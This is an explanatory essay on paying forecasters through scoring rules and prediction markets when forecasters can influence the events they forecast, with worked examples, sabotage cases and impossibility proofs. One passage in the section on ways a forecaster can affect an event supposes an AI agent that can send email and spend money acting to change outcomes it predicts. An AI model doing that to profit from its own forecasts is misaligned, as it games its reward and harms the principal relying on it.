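# Paying for forecasts without rewarding forecasters who cause harm

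## How forecasters are paid, and how the payment can reward harm

People often pay forecasters to estimate how likely an event is. For example, a company may want to know whether its product will ship on time, or a health agency may want to know how large the next influenza season will be. The buyer, whom economists call the principal, promises each forecaster a sum that depends on the forecast and on what then happens, so that accurate forecasters earn more than those who guess. Designing such payments is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to it.

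Nearly all of the classical theory assumes that forecasters cannot influence the events they forecast. This is reasonable for meteorology, where the theory began, but not for an engineer who bets on the release date of her own software, because she can delay the release. Changing an event to collect more on a forecast of it is called outcome manipulation. It differs from distorting a market's price, which misinforms the principal, because the principal may be accurately informed about a failure that the trader caused.

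In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) includes the two standard examples of how these markets can reward harm. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and a market inside a company on whether a product launch will succeed may encourage sabotage.

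In the early 2000s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the Policy Analysis Market, an online exchange for contracts on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. On 28 July 2003 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a betting parlour for terrorism. They objected, among other things, that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, before trading had opened, so nobody learned whether the danger was real at the planned stakes.

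The problem can also arise in an ordinary workplace. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a developer who buys contracts in an internal market on a software delivery date, then acts outside the market to make them pay off. It is easier to see why an ordinary, well-designed payment can push someone to do this by starting with a single forecaster and no market.

### Scoring rules and honest reports

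A scoring rule is a formula that sets the forecaster's payment from the probabilities she reported and the outcome that occurred. Take an event with two outcomes, of which the principal prefers one. Call that outcome good and the other bad, and let r be the probability that the forecaster reports for the good one. Under the quadratic rule she receives

1 − (1 − r)² if the good outcome occurs, and

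1 − r² if the bad outcome occurs.

A report of 0.8 earns 0.96 when the good outcome follows and 0.36 when it does not. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. The rule goes back to Glenn Brier. In 1950 he became the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses Brier's score today.

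The property Brier was after now has a name. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximises the forecaster's expected payment, and strictly proper if only an honest report does. The quadratic rule passes the stricter test, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes that the good outcome has probability p. If she reports r, she expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

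Her report r appears only in the last term, a penalty equal to the squared difference between r and her belief p. She avoids the penalty by reporting r = p. If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.9, the penalty is 0.04.

A payment formula can look fair and still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. One such formula pays r for the good outcome and 1 − r for the bad one. The expected payment is then pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which rises with r whenever p is above one half, so a forecaster who believes 0.6 maximizes the expected payment by reporting 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject this linear score for the same reason, despite its intuitive appeal.

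The other common rule is the logarithmic rule, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and is used by the forecasting site Metaculus. It pays ln r if the good outcome occurs and ln(1 − r) if the bad one does, usually with a multiplier b to set the size of the stakes. The forecaster expects p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The derivative with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it, so honesty is again the unique best choice. Unlike the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule doesn't limit losses, so a forecaster who reports zero for an outcome that then occurs owes an infinite amount.

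Waghmare and Ziegel note that the principal can multiply a score by any positive constant, or add any amount that depends only on the outcome, without giving the forecaster a reason to report dishonestly. The added amount doesn't affect what she reports, because her report can't change it. But if she can influence the outcome, the added amount can give her a reason to cause harm or to avoid it.

Both proofs assume that the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average payment, and that she has no other stake in the event. They also hold p fixed as r varies, which assumes that she can't influence the event. Suppose the engineer believes that a launch has a 0.2 chance of success and reports 0.2, as the principal hoped. She would then receive 0.36 if the launch succeeds and 0.96 if it fails. Her report was honest, but the difference of 0.60 gives her a reason to let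 the launch fail, which she may be able to do just by not mentioning a bug. Properness doesn't remove this incentive, since it only compares different reports about the same fixed probability.

### Why the expected payment is convex

Put r = p into the quadratic formula and the penalty vanishes, leaving what an honest forecaster expects to earn as a function of her belief:

G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p).

The value is 1 when she is certain either way and falls to 0.75 at p = 0.5, so the graph is a shallow bowl. The logarithmic rule gives G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), whose graph is also a bowl, falling from 0 at the edges to about −0.69 in the middle. Functions of this shape are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

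Every proper scoring rule has a convex G. If a forecaster's report is held fixed while her true belief p varies, her expected payment is p times one payment plus (1 − p) times the other, which is a straight line in p. Each possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule, reporting honestly gives her the highest expected payment at every belief, so G is the upper edge of all these lines, which can only bend upwards.

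The argument also runs backwards. Start from any convex curve G and pay the forecaster according to the tangent that touches the curve at her report. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so she can't do better than to choose the tangent that touches at her true belief. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, prove both directions in a few lines this way. For two outcomes Gneiting and Raftery write the payments as

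G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the good outcome occurs, and

G(r) − rG′(r) if the bad outcome occurs,

where G′ is the slope of the curve. With G(r) = 1 − r(1 − r) and slope 2r − 1, these expressions turn back into the quadratic rule. So a principal who wants honest reports has an enormous choice of rules, one for each convex curve. (Waghmare and Ziegel, like much recent work, count scores as penalties to be minimised, and in their convention the same curves appear upside down, as concave ones.)

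The first payment minus the second is G′(r), so the slope of the curve at the forecaster's report is how much more she receives if things go well than if they go badly. She is better off with the bad outcome where the curve slopes down and with the good outcome where it slopes up. If the rule is strictly proper, the slope increases with the report, so it can be zero at one report at most. At every other report, the forecaster has a financial interest in what happens. No choice of curve removes that interest, but the choice affects its direction. This makes possible principal-aligned rules, under which no forecaster gains by an action that makes the principal worse off.

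Convexity also gives the forecaster a reason to do research. At a belief of 0.5, she expects 0.75 under the quadratic rule. If a week of research will move her belief to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, she expects 0.91 afterwards, so the rule in effect pays her 0.16 for the week. But the rule rewards certainty however she comes by it. If she can make sure the launch fails, she can report zero and collect a full 1, a gain of 0.25, which is more than she expects to gain from the research. Guaranteeing success would also gain her 0.25, but most projects are much easier to wreck than to guarantee.

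### From one forecaster to a market

A principal who wants the views of twenty people could score and pay each of them separately, but this could cost up to twenty times as much as paying one person. The economist Robin Hanson found a cheaper arrangement, the market scoring rule. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) describes it as having "groups costing no more than individuals".

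A market maker, in practice a computer program, posts an opening probability for each outcome. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome occurs, each trader receives the score of the forecast she posted minus the score of the forecast she replaced, or pays the difference if it is negative. She had no control over the forecast she replaced, so subtracting its score doesn't change her best choice. If she trades only once, she should move the probabilities to what she believes. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability of the outcome that eventually occurs from r₀ to r₁ receives b·ln(r₁/r₀).

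The market maker saves money because most of the payments cancel. Each trader receives the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the previous one, so in total the market maker owes the score of the final forecast minus the score of the opening one. If the opening forecast treats N outcomes as equally likely, the loss is largest when the last trader puts probability 1 on the outcome that occurs. The loss is then b·ln 1 − b·ln(1/N) = b·ln N, or about 0.69b with two outcomes, however many people trade.

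The same cancellation also has a drawback. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) points out that adding a constant to the score for a particular outcome does not change what traders receive, because each trader gains the constant with the new forecast and loses it with the old one. A principal who wants to offset a trader's interest in the bad outcome by adding money for the good one must therefore pay that money outside the chain.

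Traders rarely see any of this, because the market maker can present itself as a shop that sells shares. Each share pays $1 if its outcome occurs. If traders hold q₁ shares in the first of two outcomes and q₂ in the second, the price of the next sliver of a share in the first is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The two prices always add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities. A trader who buys a larger bundle pays the increase in the cost function C = b·ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)). Chen and Vaughan explain that a trader who moves the prices by buying shares makes the same profit, in every outcome, as one who makes the same change by posting a forecast.

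Wang and Yu work through an example market on whether a hurricane will make landfall in Florida in 2026, with b = 1 and opening prices of 0.50. The first trader buys one Yes share for $0.62, which raises the Yes price to 0.73. If a hurricane makes landfall, she gains $0.38, which is ln(0.73/0.50). If none does, she loses her $0.62. A second trader buys two Yes shares, raising the Yes price to 0.95, and a third buys one No share, lowering it to 0.88. If a hurricane makes landfall, the market maker loses $0.57 to the three traders combined, which is within its loss limit of $0.69. Otherwise, it gains $1.43.

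The number b, called the liquidity parameter, determines how far a trade moves the price. A few shares can move the price a lot when b is small, but even heavy trading barely moves it when b is large. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science". The most a trader can win and the most the principal can lose both grow in proportion to b.

Capping the principal's loss does not cap the reward for sabotage. Suppose a company opens a market on a product launch at 0.5, with b = $100, and well-informed staff push the probability of success up to 0.9. An engineer then trades it down to 0.05 and makes the launch fail. She collects 100·ln(0.95/0.10), about $225. The company loses about $64, within its limit of $69, and the remaining $161 comes from colleagues whose forecasts were right until she intervened. She would have earned even more if they had been more confident and pushed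 the probability higher.

Markets without an automated market maker have the same problem. According to Wang and Yu's survey, the big public platforms work differently, with Polymarket matching buyers and sellers through an order book and Kalshi running as a centralised exchange. A trader on either platform who holds shares in a bad outcome still gains if it happens. Automated market makers are useful where few people trade, as in most company markets. Hanson's 2003 paper *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, which introduced them, describes market scoring rules as acting like market makers when many people trade and like simple scoring rules when few do.

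Traders can also distort a market's price without affecting the event. Someone who can trade more than once may post a misleading forecast, wait for others to follow, and then earn money by correcting them. Chen and Pennock call this bluffing, and it is why the guarantee of honesty covers only people who trade once. Wang and Yu still list manipulation among the open problems for automated market makers, and call for a design that distinguishes traders who want profit from those who want a particular outcome.

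### Three ways a forecaster can affect the event

The engineer in these examples changes the event directly, whether by sabotage or by slacking. Her forecast need not influence anybody, so she could hand it over in a sealed envelope and still profit from the failure. A commenter on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an election example in which everyone expects Bob to win, so one predictor bribes Bob to drop out and bets on Alice. The reply there is that an AI model built purely to predict can, by default, act only through its predictions. This is reassuring for such a model, but not for an AI agent that can also send email and spend money.

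A forecaster with no power over the launch may still influence the person who decides on it. Principals often ask for conditional forecasts (what happens if we launch in spring, and what if we wait until autumn?) and then choose an action by some policy, known as a decision rule. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that an expert who aims for accuracy will then steer the principal towards whichever action is more predictable. Suppose a spring launch has a 0.05 chance of success and an autumn launch has a 0.5 chance. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of about 0.95 if the principal chooses spring and only 0.75 if the principal chooses autumn. She therefore does better to report 0.01 for autumn so that the principal chooses spring. The false report doesn't lower her score, because without an autumn launch there is no outcome to check it against.

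A published forecast can also change the outcome through people other than the principal. Shah and Steinhardt's *Predictions Affecting Outcomes* gives the example of a child who gets extra training and better coaches because adults predict the child will be good at football. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the withdrawals that cause the failure. Publication can also make the predicted event less likely, as when a warning of an attack leads police to prevent it. In such cases it is not obvious what an honest report would be, because publishing the forecast changes the probability, and a forecaster with a large enough audience has some choice over the probability after publication.

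## Testing whether a payment rule rewards a harmful act

A principal can check a payment rule for this danger before anyone makes a forecast. The check compares what a harmful act would earn a forecaster with what it would cost her, in four steps:

1. List everyone who can affect the event and stands to receive money under the rule. Include people who could trade through a friend's account.
2. Estimate how much each act open to them would raise the probability of the bad outcome. Call the increase x.
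3. Estimate what the act would cost the person who commits it. This is the effort plus the expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught times the penalty.
4. For every report that a forecaster could make, take her payment if the good outcome occurs and subtract her payment if the bad one does. The result is the payment gap.

If the gap is negative, the forecaster earns more when things go badly, and the act brings her x times the size of the gap. The rule rewards the act if that amount is larger than the cost of the act.

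The multiplication works because the act moves probability x from the good outcome to the bad one, which changes her expected payment by x times the difference between the two payments. Once she has made her report, that change is the same whether the bad outcome's probability started at 0.1 or 0.7.

### Payment gaps in dollars

Under a quadratic rule scaled so that a perfect forecast earns $1,000, a forecaster who gave the bad outcome a probability of 0.9 receives $990 if it occurs and $190 if it does not. Her payment gap is −$800, so an act that raises the probability of the bad outcome by x increases her expected payment by $800x.

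| Probability reported for the bad outcome | Payment if good | Payment if bad | Payment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $190 | $990 | −$800 |
| 0.7 | $510 | $910 | −$400 |
| 0.5 | $750 | $750 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $910 | $510 | +$400 |
| 0.1 | $990 | $190 | +$800 |

Suppose that hiding a bug raises the chance of a failed launch by 0.25 and costs an engineer $150 in effort and risk. Hiding it raises her expected pay by $200 if she reported a 0.9 chance of failure, which makes it worth doing, but by only $100 if she reported 0.7. The principal doesn't know in advance what she will report, so the rule has to pass the test for the report that makes hiding the bug most profitable. Under the quadratic rule, that is a report of certain failure, where the gap (her pay if the launch succeeds minus her pay if it fails) is −$1,000. The logarithmic rule has no worst report because the gap keeps widening as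 the report approaches certainty. With a multiplier of b, it is about −2.2b at 0.9, −4.6b at 0.99 and −6.9b at 0.999. A principal who uses this rule therefore has to limit how extreme a report can be.

The easiest repair is to pay less, but this also reduces the reward for research. Cutting the scale from $1,000 to $100 divides every gap by ten, so hiding the bug is no longer profitable, whatever the forecaster reports. The week of research in the earlier example, which was worth 0.16 to the forecaster, would then earn her $16 instead of $160.

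The calculation is shorter for a trader, because her gap depends only on what she holds. If she has 500 shares that pay $1 each on the bad outcome, her gap is −$500, and raising that outcome's probability by x is worth $500x to her. The price she paid for the shares doesn't matter, because she has spent that money either way. If she also holds 300 shares in the good outcome, the positions partly cancel and her gap is −$200.

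The test should also include what a forecaster stands to gain or lose outside the market. Robin Hanson's chapter "Foul Play in Information Markets", in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), uses these stakes to calculate how much an employee may safely bet against her own project. Suppose that finishing on time is worth at least $200 to her in professional reputation, and that the company thinks a net gain of $100 from finishing on time is enough to deter her from sabotage. She may then pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, because she would still be at least $100 better off if it were on time. The company has to guess the $200, and Hanson warns that it may also have to watch for bets made through second accounts or by people who share her interests.

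Expected punishment is usually the hardest number to estimate, but a recent case gives some idea of the penalties. In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US prediction markets, settled with former congressman George Santos. The commission found that he had traded a contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading messages about his plans. He had to give up about $17,570, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years (Macey and Enriques 2026, *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*). If the first figure was his whole profit, these payments alone would deter a similar trader only if she expected at least an even chance of getting caught.

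### Planning the act before making the forecast

So far the forecaster has reported first and then looked for ways to profit, which is the case Shi and colleagues studied. A forecaster who plans the act before reporting can profit more, because she can choose the report that pays the most if she carries out the act.

Suppose she believes the project has a 0.2 probability of success. Under the unscaled quadratic rule, she expects 0.84 if she reports this and does nothing. If she sabotages the project after that report, she receives 0.96, but if she decides on sabotage first, she can report zero and receive 1, a gain of 0.16. Guaranteeing success would also gain her 0.16, just as the two gains were equal in the earlier example with a belief of 0.5. But she only has to lower the probability of success by 0.2 to wreck the project, whereas she would have to raise it by 0.8 to guarantee success.

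In general, an act that moves the probability of the good outcome from p to p′ is worth G(p′) − G(p) to someone who plans it, where G is the convex curve of expected payments. For the quadratic rule this equals

(2p − 1)(p′ − p) + (p′ − p)².

The first term is what she would earn from the act after an honest report, which is the payment gap times the change in probability. The second is the extra she earns by adjusting her report to fit the plan, and it is never negative. A principal who checks only the honest report will therefore underestimate the incentive, and may even get its direction wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives success a probability of 0.7 has a positive payment gap, so she would lose money by reporting 0.7 and then causing a failure. But if she plans the failure and reports it as certain, her expected score rises from 0.79 to 1, a gain of $210 on the $1,000 scale. The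 fourth step therefore covers every report she could make.

*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) analyses a case in which a forecaster predicts her own behaviour. A worker has to predict whether she will take a photograph by day or by night. In sunshine she prefers to work in the daytime, but on a rainy day working at night is worth 8 to her and working in the daytime is worth nothing. The probability of rain is 0.1. A strictly proper rule, the spherical rule, pays her at most 5 for her prediction. Under this rule, she predicts daytime with probability 0.9 and works at night if it rains. If the maximum payment doubles to 10, she predicts daytime with certainty and works in the daytime even if it rains.

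She loses 0.8 on average by giving up her night shift in the rain. Being fully predictable raises her expected score by about 0.47 under the smaller payment and 0.94 under the larger one, so giving up the shift is worthwhile only under the larger payment. Oka and colleagues prove that a worker can't sacrifice more than the top payment in this way. That is reassuring in their setting, where the person who pays wants her to be predictable. But it doesn't cap losses to anyone else, and a forecaster who makes herself predictable by failing may cost the principal far more than the rule pays her.

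Planning gets more complicated when two people can both trade and affect the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who later vote 0 or 1 on the outcome. Each share pays the average of their votes. The price opens at 0.5, and Alice trades first. If she raises it to 0.7, she will vote 1 whatever she privately believes. Under the quadratic rule, Bob can then earn 0.09 by pushing the price to 1 and voting 1, or 0.04 by moving it back to 0.5 and voting 0, so he votes with her. If she raises the price above 0.75, he earns more by voting against her. When Bob is likely to trade, Alice's best plan is therefore to stop at exactly 0.75, or at 0.25 if she plans to vote 0. Her price then determines Bob's vote, regardless of what he knows. The final price is perfectly accurate only because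 the traders made the outcome match it.

### How rare is sabotage for profit?

Hanson has argued since 2006 that people hardly ever sabotage events to profit from a market. His main evidence is the stock market, where the rewards are much larger. He could not find anyone who had profited by, for example, betting against a company's shares and then burning down its factory. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found no trades that exploited advance knowledge of them. Nobody linked trades to the 1982 poisonings of the painkiller Tylenol, although its maker's share price fell. The closest case was a PaineWebber employee who in 2002 spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the firm's shares fell, then set off malicious code in 1,000 of its computers. He did $3 million of damage, but the share price did not fall and investigators soon caught him.

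Hanson's explanation is that a saboteur and an investor have trouble finding each other. Share prices move for many reasons, so an investor would need a series of attacks to be reasonably sure of a profit. Few people could carry out more than one, so the investor would have to keep recruiting, and every new recruit might go to the police. Prediction markets usually have less money at stake, which makes them worse places to try such a scheme.

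*Market Sabotage is Rare*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds a 2010 case in which someone bet against a European company and poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the poisoner was caught. Hanson concedes that some schemes have worked. Criminals have sold a company's shares before attacking it with ransomware, and people have insured buildings and then burned them. He concludes that sabotage succeeds only where one person can trade with their own money, do the harm personally and feel fairly safe from detection. His first recommendation is to ensure that investigators can subpoena trading records.

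This evidence is good for large companies, though it would miss any saboteur who made the damage look like an accident. The comparison also holds only for events that are about as hard to influence as a share price. One reader commented on the post that a history of horse poisonings would be more relevant to today's betting platforms than a history of poisoned chief executives. Hanson accepts the underlying point, since both the chapter and the post make an exception for events that individuals can easily influence. The chapter's example is a market on whether a company project will meet its deadline. An engineer who keeps quiet about a bug needs no partner or capital, and nobody may ever find out that she knew. She meets all of Hanson's conditions for success, so the company is protected only if the stakes are small.

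The public platforms now list many events of this kind. According to Macey and Enriques, the number of contracts on US-registered markets grew from about 220 in all of 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. Some of these contracts depend on one person's choice of words. In sports betting, US prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers in November 2025 with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. A pitcher can throw a bad pitch almost at will, and it looks like any other bad pitch, so x is close to 1 and the cost is close to zero. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that traders have also manipulated the prices that settle Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts. Traceable trades are only a partial safeguard, because a public blockchain shows what each account did but not who owns it.

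Asked about sabotage in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* (July 2026), Hanson argued more broadly that any institution that rewards people for information also rewards them for creating it by changing the world. His examples were people who stage events to get news coverage and academics who change things to have something to write about. He added that markets do this more strongly because they are better at turning rewards into effort. That other institutions share the problem is a fair reason not to single out markets in principle, but a principal who chooses a market for its strong incentives should also expect stronger incentives to interfere.

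### Employees, insiders and the law

Inside a company, many traders may be able to influence the same event, some making it more likely and others less. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who bet on their own project and can help or hinder it. Optimists bet on success and work towards it, while pessimists bet on failure and work against it. Each employee works harder the further her belief is from the market price and the less she minds risk. If two equally cautious employees put the probability of success at 0.8 and 0.5, the market price settles at about 0.67, which is 0.13 below the optimist's belief and 0.17 above the pessimist's. They waste effort cancelling each other out, but the pessimist works harder, so the project becomes less likely to succeed. In this two-person version, the net effect is to harm projects that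 the market thinks likely to succeed and help those it thinks likely to fail. The model assumes that helping is as hard as hindering. If hindering is easier, as it often is, the net effect shifts further towards harm.

The law professors Macey and Enriques argue against barring people from prediction markets because they have inside knowledge. They say the price is the only useful thing these markets produce, and informed traders make it more accurate. They would keep existing penalties for people who misuse confidential information, such as a soldier who trades on a secret operation, but otherwise allow informed trading. Their target is manipulation, where a trader's advantage comes from her ability to affect the event.

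Macey and Enriques base their proposal on insurance law. Since 1774 British law has refused to recognise a life insurance policy taken out by someone with no genuine interest in the insured person's survival, because such a policy is a bet on a death. Macey and Enriques want exchanges and regulators to treat some event contracts the same way, and to presume against listing those that pay on a referee's call, a candidate's withdrawal or an executive's choice of words. They allow exceptions where the stakes are low, where safeguards such as position limits work, or where people need the contract to protect themselves against a real risk. They also cite a rival proposal by Turk, Holden and Haugh, who would allow more contracts and punish manipulators aggressively afterwards. Punishment adds a penalty for the act, whereas refusing to list the contract removes the payment gap that rewards it.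 Which works better depends mostly on how easily manipulation can be detected, and the case for not listing is strong for something like a single bad pitch, where detection is hard.

When a company wants a forecast of its own launch date, its engineers can influence the launch, so a contract on it meets Macey and Enriques's definition. But as Chakraborty and Das point out, people sometimes know more about an event because they can influence it. The company can either exclude its engineers and lose the forecasts it most wanted, or let them take part and change the payments, for example by adding an outcome bonus, which depends on what happens but not on the forecaster's report.

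## What no scoring rule can achieve when forecasters can act

A company that wants forecasts from its own engineers has to change how it pays them, but some changes it might try can't work. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules states the classical assumption that forecasters can't influence the outcomes they forecast. Without that assumption, a designer of scoring rules faces four limits, each with a short proof.

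All four proofs use the same simple setting. A risk-neutral forecaster submits a report and can also act, which replaces the probabilities she would otherwise face with different ones. Acting costs her nothing, nobody punishes her for it, and she has no stake in the event apart from her payment. The forecast itself doesn't affect the event. (For forecasts that do, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove a separate impossibility.)

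### No strictly proper rule leaves a forecaster indifferent to every act

Ideally, a payment would reward honesty and give the forecaster no stake in what happens. No strictly proper rule can do both. Suppose one did. An honest forecaster would then expect the same amount, c, whatever the probabilities were, since otherwise she would gain by acting to change those probabilities.

Let p and q be two different sets of probabilities, and let m be their average. A forecaster who believes m and reports it expects to earn the average of what reporting m would earn under p and under q. Under p, the honest report earns c, so reporting m must earn less than c because the rule is strictly proper. The same is true under q. The average is therefore below c, which contradicts the assumption that she also expects c when she believes m.

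This again follows from the convexity of the curve G, since a strictly convex curve can't be flat. The forecaster doesn't gain from every act, though. Under the quadratic rule, moving the probability of success from 0.1 to 0.9 would leave her expected payment unchanged. The proof shows only that some acts would raise her expected payment, and it assumes that she can carry them out.

A flat fee would make the forecaster financially indifferent to the outcome. *Convexity and incentive design* (Border) notes that a constant payment is proper, since an honest report earns as much as any other. But it isn't strictly proper, so the forecaster has no financial reason to report her true belief rather than a random number. Risk aversion doesn't help either, because the same proof applies when each payment is replaced by its value to the forecaster.

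Indifference is also more than the principal needs. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) describes the distinction Shi and colleagues draw between desirable and undesirable actions. Working harder to release software on time is desirable, so a principal-aligned rule needn't discourage it.

### Three outcomes: a safe rule can reward honesty only about the average

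Suppose a project can finish on time, finish late or be cancelled, and these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0 to the company. These numbers are its utilities, so it judges an uncertain prospect by the average. Suppose also that the forecaster can change the probabilities in any way at all. If no act that lowers the company's expected utility may raise her expected payment, then for each report r the payment must have the form

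payment = a(r) + b(r) × utility, where b(r) is zero or positive.

The proof has three steps.

1. Fix a report, and suppose that two sets of probabilities give the company the same expected utility but the second pays the forecaster more. Make the second slightly worse by moving a tiny probability to cancellation. The company is now worse off than under the first set, but the forecaster still earns more, so a harmful act pays. Equal expected utility must therefore mean equal expected payment. (If the second set already makes cancellation certain, make the first slightly better instead.)
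2. Certain lateness is worth 4 to the company, and so is a gamble with a 40% chance of finishing on time and a 60% chance of cancellation. The payment for finishing late must therefore equal 40% of the payment for finishing on time plus 60% of the payment for cancellation. This puts the three payments on a straight line when plotted against utility.
3. The line can't slope downwards, because the forecaster would then gain by getting the project cancelled.

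For example, if a report pays $600 when the project is on time and $100 when it is cancelled, it must pay $300 when the project is late. Suppose it pays $350 instead. A forecaster whose project has a 40% chance of being on time and a 60% chance of being cancelled expects $300. By calling off a risky push to meet the deadline, she could make the project 95% likely to be late and 5% likely to be cancelled. This would raise her expected payment to $337.50 but lower the company's expected utility from 4 to 3.8.

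The straight-line form also protects the company from someone who plans a harmful act before reporting. No report pays more, on average, when the company's expected utility is lower, so the best report after a harmful act can't pay more, on average, than the best report without it.

This protection limits what the company can learn from the forecaster. Her expected payment is a(r) + b(r) × the company's expected utility under her belief, so her belief affects her payment only through that expected utility. The beliefs "surely late" and "40% on time, 60% cancelled" both give an expected utility of 4. The same reports are best for forecasters with either belief, so no such rule can give them a strict reason to report differently.

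The rule can still strictly reward honesty about the average itself. Let the forecaster report a single number m between 0 and 10, and pay her, in dollars,

50 + m × utility − m²/2.

If she thinks the average is μ and reports m, she expects a payment of 50 + μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2, which is highest when m = μ. A report of 4 pays $82 if the project is on time, $58 if it is late and $42 if it is cancelled. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) explains that L. J. Savage showed the tangent construction works for averages as it does for probabilities. Alignment narrows the choice of rules, because any amount added for an outcome must also be a straight-line function of utility.

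A forecaster who knows the project will be late may still say so, since she loses no money by telling the truth. But she has no financial reason to find out. If a week of research would tell her whether the project is certain to be late or is the 40–60 gamble, she expects $58 either way and earns nothing extra for the work. The company might badly want the answer before booking a venue for the launch. The company also can't reward her for predicting the cause of a delay. If a delay caused by a software bug and one caused by a supplier are equally bad for the company, it must pay her the same for either.

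Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove a parallel result for experts who recommend a decision. They also note that two outcomes are a special case because the average of a quantity with only two possible values determines its whole distribution. If success is worth 10 and failure 0, an expected utility of 7 means the probability of success is 0.7. Any two payments also lie on a straight line, so alignment requires only that the payment for success is never less than the payment for failure. The principal needs a curve G that is strictly convex and never slopes down. Honesty and alignment are then compatible, provided the principal prefers one of the two outcomes and knows which.

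### When the principal doesn't know which outcome is harmful

Suppose a company's board is divided over the merits of a merger, and the company asks its advisers to predict whether the merger will go through. The advisers can help the merger along or obstruct it. The company wants a payment rule that won't reward them for doing harm, whatever the board eventually concludes about the merger.

For a given report, let the rule pay A if the merger succeeds and B if it fails. If the merger is good for the company, the forecaster must not earn more by obstructing it, so A must be at least B. If the merger is bad, the forecaster must not earn more by helping it, so B must be at least A. The rule can satisfy both conditions only if A equals B.

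The payment now depends on the report but not on what happens. If one report pays more than another, every adviser will choose the higher-paying one, whatever she believes. To prevent this, the company has to pay advisers a flat fee regardless of what they report.

Shi and colleagues give a way to measure this loss in a 2009 erratum to their paper. They compare honesty with a dummy report, meaning one a forecaster could submit every time regardless of belief. A rule provides incentive c if, for every dummy report, there is some belief under which honesty pays at least c more. Under the quadratic rule, the safest dummy report is 0.5, and honesty pays up to 0.25 more, or $250 if a perfect forecast earns $1,000. Under a flat fee, honesty never pays more than a dummy report.

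The argument assumes that the rule must be safe in both cases. A board that thinks the merger is probably good could treat success as the better outcome and accept a rule that is safe on average. If the board were wrong, the rule would reward harm, and advisers who already knew the board was wrong could exploit the rule. It is safer for the board to make up its mind before it asks for forecasts. A public market can't do this, because the people who rely on its prices may disagree about whether the event should happen.

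### Paying nothing after a failure

Paying forecasters nothing when a bad outcome happens removes their reason to report honestly. A company that knows which outcome is bad may still want this rule, because nobody could then profit from a failure and a manager would find it easier to defend than a bonus for predicting one.

Suppose the company uses the quadratic rule on the $1,000 scale but pays only if the launch succeeds. If a forecaster believes that the probability of success is 0.2 and reports that, she has a one-in-five chance of receiving $360, so she expects $72. If she reports certain success instead, she has the same chance of receiving $1,000, so she expects $200. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 also maximizes her expected payment by reporting certain success.

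The same thing happens under any other formula. Suppose a forecaster who reports r is paid g(r) for success and nothing for failure. If she gives success a probability p, she expects p × g(r). Whenever p is above zero, her best report is the one that makes g(r) largest, regardless of what p is. If p is zero, she doesn't care what she reports. Honesty is optimal for every forecaster only if g(r) is the same for every report, which makes the payment a fixed bonus for success.

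Any fixed payment after a failure has the same effect as a payment of zero, because a scoring rule can discourage forecasters from exaggerating the chance of success only if exaggerating lowers their payment when the launch fails. In the three-outcome project, fixing the payment for cancellation at zero reduces the aligned formula to b(r) × utility, and every forecaster chooses the report with the largest b(r).

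With two outcomes, a forecaster who reports a probability r of success receives G(r) − rG′(r) after a failure. The derivative of this payment is −rG″(r), which is negative wherever the curve bends upwards, so under a strictly proper rule the failure payment falls as the report becomes more optimistic. At most one report can therefore earn exactly zero after a failure. If the company can't charge its forecasters, only a report of certain success can earn zero, and everyone else must receive something when the launch fails. The rule can still be principal-aligned, as long as each of them would have received at least as much if the launch had succeeded.

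### Relaxing the assumptions

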